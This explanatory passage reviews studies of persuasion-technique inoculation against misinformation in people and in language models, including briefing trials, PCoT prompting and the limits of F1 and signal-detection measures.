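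Some of the data were too limited to be conclusive. Two of the *Bad News* experiments had fewer than 60 players each in the reanalysis, and each test contained 18 false headlines but only three true ones, so the result depended heavily on how people judged those three. In a *Go Viral!* survey of 1,771 players, AUC rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 while suspicion grew more clearly, but the players had little room to improve their AUC.

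Proponents of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this evidence fairly persuasive but points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as unrealistic false headlines, adding more of them does not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 experiment by Hoes and colleagues, in which participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false.

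In the *Bad News* experiments, the researchers wrote the 18 false headlines themselves, three for each technique in the game, and took the true ones from real news. A player could do well on such a test by recognising the techniques, even if many real falsehoods don't use them.

Trials also differ in whether they ask people to recognise manipulation or falsehood, which are not the same. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested 50-second videos about scapegoating, taking things out of context and discrediting opponents. All three improved people's ability to recognise manipulative content, but 20-second versions had largely no effect on this ability.

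Inoculation does not always make people more suspicious of true statements. In an exploratory analysis, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found that an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations). It had no appreciable effect on how well they judged true statements.

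### Five briefings for people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues tested whether their 13 groups of persuasion strategies, drawn from fact-checked claims, could help people judge new claims. They randomly divided 749 US adults into five groups:

- **No briefing.**
- **Accuracy prompt.** Participants considered whether a claim was accurate, to the best of their knowledge.
- **Reminder alone.** Participants read that a persuasion strategy does not by itself make a claim false.
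- **Strategies alone.** Participants read about the 13 groups, how common each is and which tend to appear together, then practised on three claims with feedback.
- **Full briefing.** Participants received both the strategies and the reminder.

Each person then rated the believability of 7 true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7. The main outcome was discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings for true and false claims.

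The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial had about 150 people per group and would have needed about 700 to have an 80% chance of detecting the reported effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The result is compatible with no benefit, but also with a gain of more than half a point.

A secondary measure was slightly more favourable. The chance that a participant ranked a true claim above a false one was 76% without a briefing and 80% with the full briefing. This difference was barely significant before any correction for multiple tests.

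The benefit was concentrated in claims on unfamiliar topics:

| Claims | Change in the gap with the full briefing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | +0.42 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| Familiar | +0.04 | −0.43 to 0.50 |

Guo and colleagues planned the test for this pattern in advance, and the result was significant (p = 0.0004). However, participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have affected their answers. The interval for familiar claims is also wide enough to include a gain of 0.42.

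The briefings did not make people more cynical. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, while the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points. Critics of the inoculation games had looked for this pattern and not found it.

It is less certain that knowledge of the strategies produced the gain. Participants given the full briefing named a taught strategy in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, and participants given no briefing did so in 1.3%. The briefed participants may have used the strategies without naming them. But the strategy briefings took longer to read, and 15% of the people assigned to them dropped out, compared with 8% in the other groups. Those who stayed may have been more careful readers, although adjusting for the dropout did not reverse the result.

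### The same briefings for language models

Guo and colleagues also gave the five briefings to GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ended in October 2023. The model rated 240 false and 40 true claims about later events while simulating 50 US adults.

| Briefing | Gap between true and false claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 |
| Reminder alone | 1.00 |
| Strategies alone | 1.61 |
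| Full briefing | 2.06 |

The full briefing widened the gap between the model's average ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as in people. It raised the average rating of true claims from 4.03 to 4.69 and lowered that of false claims from 3.25 to 2.63. The gain was slightly larger for false claims about which the model reported having no reliable facts.

The strategies may be less useful elsewhere than they were in this test. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. A briefing on persuasion may therefore have helped the model tell two writing styles apart, as well as truth from falsehood. The trial with people used claims from the same set, so it has the same limitation.

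The model also had to name the strategies in a claim before rating it, but only in the two strategy briefings, so some of its gain could come from examining each claim more closely. The 50 simulated adults were all the same model, so their agreement shows little about how another model would respond.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a second model, responded differently. For claims about which it reported having no reliable facts, the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims was 0.88 without a briefing. A briefing on the strategies without the reminder narrowed the gap to 0.44, because the average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 and the rating of false claims did not fall. Adding the reminder widened the gap to 1.96.

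The models were reminded to judge a claim's plausibility separately from its style, and to suspect only claims that were both implausible and full of persuasion strategies. This matters because true claims use persuasion strategies too, and a model that treats an appeal to fear as a sign of falsehood will rate an accurate warning as less credible.

GPT-4o-mini avoided that mistake even without the reminder. The reminder widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 1.61 to 2.06, but did not make it better at ranking true claims above false ones, since the AUC stayed about the same (0.81 to 0.82). The strategies alone also did not detectably lower people's belief in true claims. The reminder is still a sensible precaution, because it adds only a few sentences and prevented a serious error in one of the two models.

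In a 2024 study that Guo and colleagues cite, Pennycook and colleagues similarly found that inoculating people against emotional manipulation improved their discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt.

The same knowledge can also help an attacker write more convincing falsehoods.

### Asking a model to analyse persuasion first

In their PCoT study, Modzelewski and colleagues used persuasion techniques to help models detect disinformation without any further training. The method has two steps:

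1. The model reads definitions of the six European technique groups and their techniques. It then states whether each group appears in the text and explains why.
2. The model receives the text again, together with its own analysis, and decides whether the text is disinformation.

Across five models, five datasets and three prompt styles, this raised the average F1 from 0.711 to 0.815. The gain was larger for articles (0.715 to 0.842) than for social media posts (0.700 to 0.758). Combining both steps in a single prompt produced about half the improvement, with an F1 of 0.765.

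A model can sometimes raise its F1 just by answering "disinformation" more often, a problem similar to the one in the dispute over inoculation. Suppose 350 of 1,000 texts are disinformation. A model that catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 8% of the credible texts has an F1 of 0.69. If it flags more texts without discriminating any better, it might catch 80% and wrongly flag 21%, and its F1 would rise to 0.73.

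This probably does not explain the whole improvement. The models also got significantly more texts right overall with the two-step method, whereas the model in this example would get slightly fewer right. Still, a model that had answered "disinformation" much too rarely could improve on both measures by giving that answer more often.

Most of the gain came from directing the models' attention to persuasion at all, rather than from the detailed definitions. When Modzelewski and colleagues gave the models a general definition of persuasion that did not mention the technique groups, the average F1 was 0.791, which preserved about three quarters of the improvement.

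Analysing a text for malicious intent, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, can also help models detect disinformation. In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026), this approach outperformed competing methods by an average of 9% in English, and by more in other languages. The gain from analysing persuasion may therefore come partly from examining a text for signs of manipulation, whatever list of signs the model uses.

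One of the three ordinary prompts already told the model to think step by step, and that alone was not enough. A fuller test would also have the model write an equally long analysis of something unrelated to manipulation, such as the text's grammar.

A later comparison by Luo and colleagues suggests that a classifier trained without technique labels can learn much of the same information. They trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, on COVID-19 texts labelled only as credible or not, and tested it on all five datasets.

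| Texts | Persuasion analysis, macro-F1 | RoBERTa-large, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.822 | 0.814 |
| Articles | 0.844 | 0.758 |
| Posts | 0.768 | 0.927 |

The overall scores are almost equal, but RoBERTa-large had an advantage on the posts, which came from the same two collections as its training texts. The persuasion analysis did better on articles, most of which came from collections not used to train RoBERTa-large. The persuasion analysis may therefore be more useful for unfamiliar material, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole difference to the techniques.

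### Falsehoods with no detectable technique

Modzelewski and colleagues also split the texts according to whether the model had found at least one technique group.

| Texts | F1 with ordinary prompts | F1 with persuasion analysis |
|---|---|---|
| At least one group found | 0.753 | 0.847 |
| No group found | 0.368 | 0.392 |

Part of this difference arises because disinformation is rarer among texts without a detected technique, and F1 falls when the category it measures is rare. At the average rates in the study, disinformation would make up about 41% of texts with a technique and 13% of those without. A detector that caught 80% of disinformation and wrongly flagged 10% of credible texts in both groups would have an F1 of 0.82 for texts with a technique and 0.65 for those without. The actual fall to 0.392 is much larger, so the models were also worse at judging texts in which they had found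 no technique.

An invented example shows why:

> The water company recorded 14 sewage spills in March.

If the true number was 140, the sentence is seriously misleading, but it contains no insult, appeal or emotive word to label. A reader would have to check the company's records. Modzelewski and colleagues likewise conclude that fact-checking matters more for such texts.

Analysing persuasion could even make a model's judgements worse here. A model that has just written that a text contains no manipulation may therefore judge the text credible. That would explain why the F1 of Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.295 to 0.177 on these texts, although the other four models improved slightly.

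### How much the techniques add to the facts

These results suggest that persuasion techniques are only weak evidence of whether a claim is true. People who had the full briefing ranked true claims above false ones only about four percentage points more often than people without one, and that gain may depend on the machine-written style of the false claims.

Knowing the techniques seems to help most when readers don't know the facts, because they then have only the wording and general plausibility to go on. This would explain why the briefing helped people more with unfamiliar topics. Someone who already knows how many spills the company recorded can reject the figure of 14 even when it is stated calmly, and can accept a correct figure even from an angry campaigner.

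The evidence for that explanation is indirect, because a person or model can be familiar with a topic without knowing whether a claim about it is true. Guo and colleagues did not test people or models that knew the relevant facts. A direct test would give participants verified facts about half of the claims and measure whether the briefing still improved their judgements of that half.
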